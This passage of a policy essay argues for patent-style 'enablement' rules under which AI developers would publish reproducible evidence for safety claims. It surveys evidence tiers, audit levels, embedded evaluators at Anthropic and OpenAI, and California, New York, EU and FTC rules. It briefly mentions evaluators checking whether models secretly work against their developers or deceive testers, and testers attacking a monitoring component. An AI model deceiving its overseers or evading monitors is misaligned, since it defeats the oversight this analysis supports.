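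A regulator could adapt these rules to safety claims roughly as follows.

| | Microbe under US patent rules | Model behind a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A living sample | The exact model version, its filters and system prompt, the test prompts, the scoring rules and the transcripts |
| First check | The depositary confirms that the sample is alive | A custodian confirms that the model runs and answers much as it does in the transcripts |
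| Access | Anyone, after the grant | Approved testers, who can send prompts but get no copy of the weights |
| Duration | At least 30 years | As long as the developer makes the claim or people use the model |
| Loss of the deposit | The owner must replace it | The developer must withdraw the claim or re-test a new version |

Access has to be narrower for models than for microbes, because a patent owner can sue a rival who sells products made with her microbe, while a developer whose weights leaked might not know whom to sue. A single depositary holding the weights of every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. It would probably be safer for each developer to keep its own weights and give the depositary a hash of them, which would reveal any change. Testers would still need some assurance that the model they were testing was the one with that hash.

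Prompts and transcripts take up far less space, so the custodian could hold them itself. Reviewers could then re-score the old answers without running the model, even after the developer had retired it. This would take few resources and could expose an automated judge's mistakes.

Patent law also deals with inventions that are too dangerous to publish. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it, and roughly 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. Examiners still check the application, including whether it enables the invention, but the office withholds the patent until it lifts the order. The inventor therefore gets no monopoly while the public can't read her disclosure, though she may get compensation.

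A safety rule that copied patent law strictly would bar developers from supporting public claims with secret tests, even tests that officials had examined and found convincing. That seems too harsh, because a hospital or a government benefits from knowing that competent people have checked a weapons-related test.

### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

The Oxford proposal is a compromise that ties the strength of a claim to who can see the evidence. Authors would choose one of three tiers for each claim in their inventory.

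| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, version and instructions for re-running the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
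| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | A public statement of the claim and why nobody can review the evidence | Background only |

A developer with restricted evidence may still describe what it did, but it may not use that evidence to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that it is fit for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. It resembles reading down a patent claim, except that the developer has to do it before publication.

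Authors will be tempted to choose a tier that lets them avoid publishing their evidence. The ordinary reviewers would therefore check that the tier suits the claim, and the confidential panel could move evidence that isn't sensitive into the public tier. The panel would work through a network of approved hosts with secure facilities, since a conference can't easily store weapons tests itself.

The proposal's example of restricted evidence is a live test of whether a model helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such tests are among the most important for a release decision, so the rule could leave a careful developer unable to mention its best evidence in its own defense. However, some outsiders, including government institutes and SecureBio, already evaluate models for these dangers. Developers should seldom need the restricted tier if they can find a reviewer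 with the right clearance, and the rule gives them a reason to look for one.

### How much an auditor can vouch for

An independent auditor may have read a few documents or spent months inside the company. In a January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
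|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems over a limited period, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
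| AAL-4 | Check enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Since the top two levels aren't feasible, no audit today can rule out a determined company hiding something important. An AAL-1 auditor might accurately report that a model refused 99% of the prompts in the company's records without knowing whether the company had left out an unfavorable test. Auditors should therefore state the level next to their conclusion, as they would state an interval next to a refusal rate.

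Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance when the company changes the model. For the most sensitive material, they suggest letting only some auditors see it, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI model summarize it for the auditors.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

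Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

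Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions to METR's publications but can't veto them. METR may reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

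The assessors' own announcements give more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
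| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal | Whether findings depended on redacted material | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

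OpenAI has no general veto over Transluce's report, but Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which amounts to a veto over those results. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, but not the public. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

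Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

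Access to Slack would help an evaluator little in re-running a refusal test, but it would help more in checking a claim that something is absent. An employee might mention an embarrassing test there that is missing from the official records, and the evaluator can't request a document she doesn't know exists.

### The Claude Mythos Preview redactions

Anthropic concluded in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from the model's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

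Vishwarupe and colleagues use the model's release to illustrate the gap they want to close. Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report, and its tests of the model's abilities depended heavily on internal methods, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the results behind the safety claims. They point out that this was still the most cooperative disclosure by any developer at the time.

Anthropic clarified several passages of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it. The changelog explains that testers had attacked one key component of the system that monitors the model, not the whole system. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a reader of the original version would have had little chance of noticing the problem. A reviewer with the test records could have compared them with the text before publication.

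Under the three-tier rule, the strength of Anthropic's "very low" claim would depend on who had read the redacted sections. If an approved reviewer had read them and agreed with the conclusion, the claim would have strong but qualified support. If nobody outside the company had read them, Anthropic could not use those sections to justify releasing the model. A redacted report should therefore state, for each redaction, who has read the text, why it was removed and whether the conclusion depends on it.

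A reviewer with private access can change what a company tells the public. METR read five passages that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) had judged that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

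Something similar happened with Anthropic's next report, in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers who saw only the public report could not have known how close the judgment was.

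### Can the public trust confidential reviewers?

Few people can do this work. METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours on roughly one question, so the 1,000 hours per system card imagined earlier would not cover even one such investigation. Most claims would need less, because re-running a documented refusal test is far simpler than working out what drives a company's progress. It would make sense to save confidential review for claims whose evidence can't be public.

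Reviewers may also be too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

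Payment can also create a conflict of interest. METR took no money from Anthropic for its investigation, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't look for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that can withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

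These measures would help more with money and careers than with friendships. METR's willingness to criticize two of Anthropic's reports is some evidence that it isn't captured, but nobody can count the criticisms it might have softened. Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer while access is voluntary, because a company can decline to renew it, which a legal right of access would prevent.

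The third worry is leaks. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that had been exposed by accident, but failed. METR believes no sensitive data was taken in either incident, but it called both near misses. Every additional organization that holds weapons tests or model weights is another place attackers can steal them from. The risk is lower when evaluators work on the developer's own machines, as METR and Transluce do, but the developer can then watch what the evaluators examine.

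Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators' work. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that outsiders will have to trust reviewers not to lie, but thinks outsiders shouldn't also have to trust the reviewers' judgment on difficult scientific questions.

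METR's November report on Anthropic fell well short of that goal. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other AI developers, which is a worry more about competition than about weapons. METR began the work in August, two months before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, so later reports may contain more.

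METR still published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on its main measure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions rest on hidden material, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted that material correctly.

METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could give the same private evidence to two teams that don't confer, and publish whether they reached the same conclusion. If they disagreed, the public would know that the claim depended heavily on who reviewed it, and the developer wouldn't have to publish any test questions.

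## Who could impose the requirement, and what do existing laws already demand?

California, New York and the European Union all require the largest AI developers to describe their safety testing, but none of them makes a developer publish enough for outsiders to re-run a test. The EU comes closest, but it has developers send the details to a regulator rather than publish them. American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it, but doesn't require the company to publish that evidence.

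### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card.

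The report must include "summaries" of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't specify details they must contain, such as prompts, scoring rules or settings. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs stating that it tested for weapons uplift and found that the uplift was below its threshold.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escape control. The law mostly does not cover claims about bias or about conversations with suicidal users.

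SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and bases the number on a decent test but publishes nothing about it. The developer has probably complied with this rule. In patent law, a specification that discloses too little fails the enablement requirement even if the inventor acted in good faith.

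Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the state could examine the evidence behind a disputed claim years after the developer made it.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in the top group. The ban on misleading statements also applies to smaller developers, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030.

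In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing", because the law mostly requires a company to follow a plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The group could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's framework because the framework was public, but it would have had a much harder time showing that a refusal rate was wrong.

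In September 2026, California passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about who may audit AI companies. The state will set criteria for independent verification organizations and open a registry of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that California was setting its own standards before national and international ones were ready. The audits cover the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer has a procedure for reviewing its system cards without re-running any of the tests they report.

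### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

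The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same size thresholds, summaries of risk assessments and ban on misleading statements as SB 53, with the same exception. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics, which is slightly stricter than California's requirement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the law creates no private right to sue.

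New York also gets a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require prompts, scoring rules and a scope statement for each safety claim in a transparency report, without a new statute. Developers might argue in court that lawmakers required only summaries.

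Large developers will pay the office's costs in proportional shares, so its income won't depend on how many claims it approves.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out adversarial testing and document it.

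The article is short, so most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A group of independent experts, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), wrote its safety chapter. Until a European standard is ready, developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

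A developer that signs must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report describes how the developer ran its tests, which tasks they contained, how it scored them and how hard it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

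The Code also covers part of measurement validity. METR's (2025) framework outline, derived from the Code, lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as standards for evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the Code's requirement that testers try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must use outside evaluators unless they can't find anyone qualified or the model is about as safe as one that already complies.

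This is much closer to an enablement rule than anything in the two American laws, but the full version goes only to officials. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Five samples would help the AI Office understand a test, but nobody could repeat the test from them. The office can ask for more.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. Enforcement should be manageable, since the safety chapter's drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement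 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | Its framework, and its assessments of catastrophic risk | The same | Its tests, safeguards and reasons for release |
| To whom | The public | The public | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
| Detail about tests | Summaries | Summaries | Methods, scoring and at least five samples per test |
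| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, as the National Law Review notes.

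The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also contains a rule that depends on whether outsiders can repeat a result. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse images, or realistic sexual images of people who haven't consented, if this output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they follow the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. So an outsider who can reliably get past the safeguards has evidence against the provider. Few people can legally repeat such tests, but the regulation allows for legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defense, which may help.

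### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need to persuade a court or Congress to override it.

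In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher version that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would also override state laws.

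Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so the California and New York laws stand. If Congress replaces them with federal audits, auditors would see far more than a transparency report contains, but the public might no longer get the report.

### The advertising rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, has held since the 1970s that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises test results must have tests that support them. Evidence it gathers after making a claim seldom helps, much as an inventor can't fix an inadequate patent specification with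 later experiments.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, hardly better than tossing a coin. Workado had said that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to work well only on academic writing. A scope statement would have exposed the problem before anyone ran a test.

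Workado settled without paying a fine. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars the company from making claims about the tool's accuracy unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement.

An earlier case involved claims closer to safety. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no gender or racial bias and couldn't be fooled by a photo or video. Both are claims that something is absent, which are the hardest kind to support with good evidence.

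The FTC could probably treat many safety claims the same way. "Our safest model yet" may be too vague, but "refuses 99% of harmful requests" is objective, and a customer might well choose a model because of it. The rule would apply less clearly to a system card written mainly for researchers, and hardly at all to an academic paper.

The FTC's rule also differs from enablement because it required Workado to have evidence but gave nobody outside the company a right to see it. Outsiders could still check the 98% figure because the tool was on sale and anyone can collect texts written by people and by machines. The FTC would find it far harder to test a claim that a model gives no help with biological weapons, and would need the developer's records and experts of its own.

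### Free-speech limits

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under that decision, a state may make a business add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information to its advertising if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't too burdensome.

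An enablement rule fits *Zauderer* fairly well if it applies only when a developer chooses to make a safety claim. The number of prompts, the scoring rules and the model version are facts, and disclosing them keeps the claim from misleading people. A developer could still argue that handing over its whole test set is too burdensome.

Courts have been less tolerant of laws that make companies give opinions. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's laws in 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses report how their services might harm children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A rule that made every developer state how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe would be open to the same challenge,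 and SB 53's risk summaries might be too.

The government would have most trouble regulating research papers, which get stronger constitutional protection than advertising. Requiring official approval before a company may publish a safety claim would also be legally risky, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that restrict speech in advance. Private organizations don't face these constitutional limits, so a conference can reject a paper for lacking evidence.

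### Enforcers other than regulators

Conferences and journals are the natural choice to enforce the requirement for papers, because they already have expert reviewers and researchers care about rejection. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this route for their NeurIPS proposal. But a company doesn't have to submit its system card to a conference, so the requirement wouldn't cover the claims that matter most to buyers.

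Governments could instead impose the requirement through their own purchasing. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to get documents such as model cards from companies that sell them language models. An agency could also require evidence that can be re-run as a condition of the contract, then test the model before paying. Of the options here, this is the closest to the patent bargain, because the developer would have to supply the evidence or lose the sale. Small buyers such as a single hospital have little bargaining power, but they could join together or copy the government's terms. Other buyers gain nothing from the evidence, though, if it stays in the contract file.

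An insurer has its own money at stake, and if it can't estimate a risk, it can refuse to cover it or ask for better evidence. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. If an application contains a material misstatement, insurance law can also let the insurer cancel the policy. But insurers care about losses they might have to pay for, so a safety claim about a catastrophe that would bankrupt everyone involved may interest them less than one about chatbots giving bad medical advice.

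Standards bodies could settle what a skilled practitioner knows, how many prompts a refusal test needs and which settings a report must list. They can't punish anybody, but regulators and buyers could refer to their standards. In the EU, a developer that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the law. Standards take years to write, and the EU cited delays in writing them as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules. A standard that fixed particular test prompts would soon be out of date, so it would be better for standards to specify what developers disclose.

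Developers could also adopt the requirement voluntarily, by promising in their safety frameworks to publish a scope statement and test materials for every safety claim, or to let approved reviewers see what they can't publish. In California that promise would have some legal force, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

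### Which claims to cover

If a rule covered every statement about safety, even blog posts, interviews and cautious research findings would need evidence files, and the trivial ones would overwhelm officials. Limiting the rule to catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does, would leave out most of what a hospital or school needs to know.

It would make more sense to start with claims that developers use to justify releasing a model or to sell it. The rule should apply equally to system cards, advertisements and tweets, since a developer could otherwise make a careful claim in the system card and exaggerate it in a tweet. The rule could exempt small developers at first, as existing laws mostly do. But a small company that advertises a model as safe for children probably shouldn't be exempt just because it used little computing power.

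### Who has to prove what

Patent examiners have to justify a refusal, and under SB 53 the attorney general has to show that a statement was misleading. Advertising law is stricter for companies because the FTC, which still has to prove its case, can win by showing that a company had no reasonable basis for its claim, even if nobody knows whether the claim is true.

California already lets state officials demand the facts behind an advertisement, but private plaintiffs must prove that the advertisement is false, as a state appeals court held in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003). Proving this is often impossible for someone who can't see the evidence.

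A developer making a safety claim should have to produce its evidence, since it ran the test and knows what it left out. The burden could then move to the challenger, who would have to follow the published procedure and report a different result, or identify a gap that made re-running the test impossible. The developer would then have to explain the difference. Two runs will rarely give identical figures even when both parties are honest, so the rule should set in advance how large a difference is acceptable. For example, an outsider who gets 98.7% has not shown that a developer's reported 99% of 1,000 prompts is wrong.

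### Before or after publication

Patent offices examine an application before granting a patent, which usually takes over two years. Developers often replace a model within months, so an AI office that worked at that pace would often approve claims about models that had already been replaced. Advance approval would also raise the free-speech problem.

The office could instead have developers file their evidence on the day they publish a claim, then check a random sample and every claim it considers especially important. Similarly, the EU's AI Office receives a developer's report around the time of release but doesn't have to approve it. If the office checks claims only after publication, some false ones will circulate for a while. For the most dangerous models, a government might want the evidence some weeks before release. It could test the model in that time without deciding what the developer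 may say about it.

### Who may challenge a claim

In both California and New York, a researcher who finds a misleading safety claim can only complain and hope that the attorney general acts. Competitors are in a better position because they can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. They know the technology and have money for lawyers, but they may challenge a claim to harass a rival, or keep quiet because their own claims are no better.

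If a safety rule let anyone file a challenge with the regulator, some challenges would be frivolous. To discourage these, the rule could require challengers to submit a record of their attempt to re-run the test behind the safety claim, or to identify the missing item that prevented an attempt. AI agents will make such attempts easy, so the regulator should expect many challenges and group those that raise the same point. The developer should have a fixed time to reply, perhaps 30 days, and the regulator should publish both the challenge and the reply unless they contain dangerous material.

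### Withdrawn, narrowed or fined

Narrowing the claim should be the usual remedy, for constitutional as well as practical reasons. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration couldn't ban health claims for dietary supplements because they might mislead, without considering whether a disclaimer would prevent that. A court might likewise expect an AI regulator to try requiring the qualifier "in 1,000 plain English prompts" before ordering a developer to drop its refusal claim.

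Withdrawal is appropriate when a claim has no evidence to support it, or when it fails after outsiders repeat the test and the developer can't explain why. The developer should have to post the correction where it made the original claim and notify its customers, as Workado had to do.

Fines are best kept for developers that hide or invent evidence, ignore a correction order or repeat the same exaggeration. A developer that made an honest mistake in a hard test shouldn't pay the same as one that never ran the test. Fines also have to be large enough to matter, and a share of turnover, as in the EU, scales with the company's size, unlike California's $1 million.

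Customers may need a remedy of their own. Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. In 2024, the FTC accused it of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons, and the settlement let some of those schools cancel their contracts. A hospital that chose a model because of a safety claim could get the same right if the developer has to withdraw or substantially narrow that claim.

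## Would companies say less, and would another standard work better?

The main weakness of the comparison with patents is that an inventor must explain her invention to get a patent, while a developer can sell its model without explaining its safety tests. If an enablement requirement applied only to published safety claims, a developer could avoid it by publishing none.

The rule might also encourage vague claims such as "our safest model yet," which a company could make without disclosing prompts or a scoring guide. A regulator could prevent some of these by copying patent law's rule against indefinite claims and rejecting any safety claim that no test result could contradict, but it would have more trouble with companies that stop making safety claims.

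### Green claims in Canada

In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to support environmental claims about their business in line with an "internationally recognized methodology". The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, wiped its website and social media, according to the radio station CKOM. Norton Rose Fulbright's *2025 budget proposes amending Competition Act greenwashing provisions* reports that many other companies heavily amended or withdrew their claims. The law firm mainly blames uncertainty, because the law didn't define the methodology and activist groups might sue.

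Keith Stewart of Greenpeace Canada thought the alliance had deleted its net zero claims because they "do not pass the sniff test", according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Pathways Alliance pulled climate content as greenwashing rules tightened*. If he was right, the rule worked as intended. But some of the claims that companies withdrew may have been true, and nobody seems to have counted how many. The episode is good evidence that companies will say less, but not that the public lost useful information.

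In March 2026 Canada dropped the methodology requirement and stopped private parties from bringing cases over inadequate evidence, according to Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*. Companies still need "adequate and proper substantiation". An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by publishing examples of acceptable evidence before allowing challenges.

AI developers sometimes stay silent even without an enablement requirement. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it "is not a frontier model", according to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. Stanford HAI noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Researchers found 13 AI agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most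 AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in 1981 why sellers may be unable to hide poor quality by staying silent. Suppose five developers know that their models refuse 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of harmful requests. A hospital doesn't know these figures but can verify any that a developer publishes. If nobody published, the hospital would expect the average, about 85%, from every model. The three best developers would therefore gain by publishing. The hospital would then expect 70% from the other two, so the developer at 80% would publish as well. Only the worst developer would stay silent, and the hospital could infer that its figure was low.

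This works only if the hospital knows that every developer has a figure and can trust the ones it sees. An enablement rule would help with trust. Without one, the developer whose figure is 60% can claim 99%, and careful developers get little credit. Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing describes how responsible developers spend more on safety than less cautious ones who make similar claims.

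However, the rule also makes publishing more expensive, which can keep even fairly good developers silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect, and publishing evidence costs the equivalent of c points. If every developer below some cutoff t stays silent, buyers expect a silent developer's quality to be t/2. A developer at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. A cost of 5 points silences the bottom 10% of developers, and a cost of 30 silences the bottom 60%. The regulator should therefore keep the cost of publishing evidence as low as it can.

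Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information from another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the players receiving the information weren't skeptical enough when nothing was revealed, unless they got repeated feedback.

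A hospital using a model gets plenty of feedback on how well it summarizes patient notes, but almost none on whether it would help a terrorist. Even a hospital that suspected it would has little reason to pay more for a safer model, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the most serious risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of its ranking, and suggested that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to stand out.

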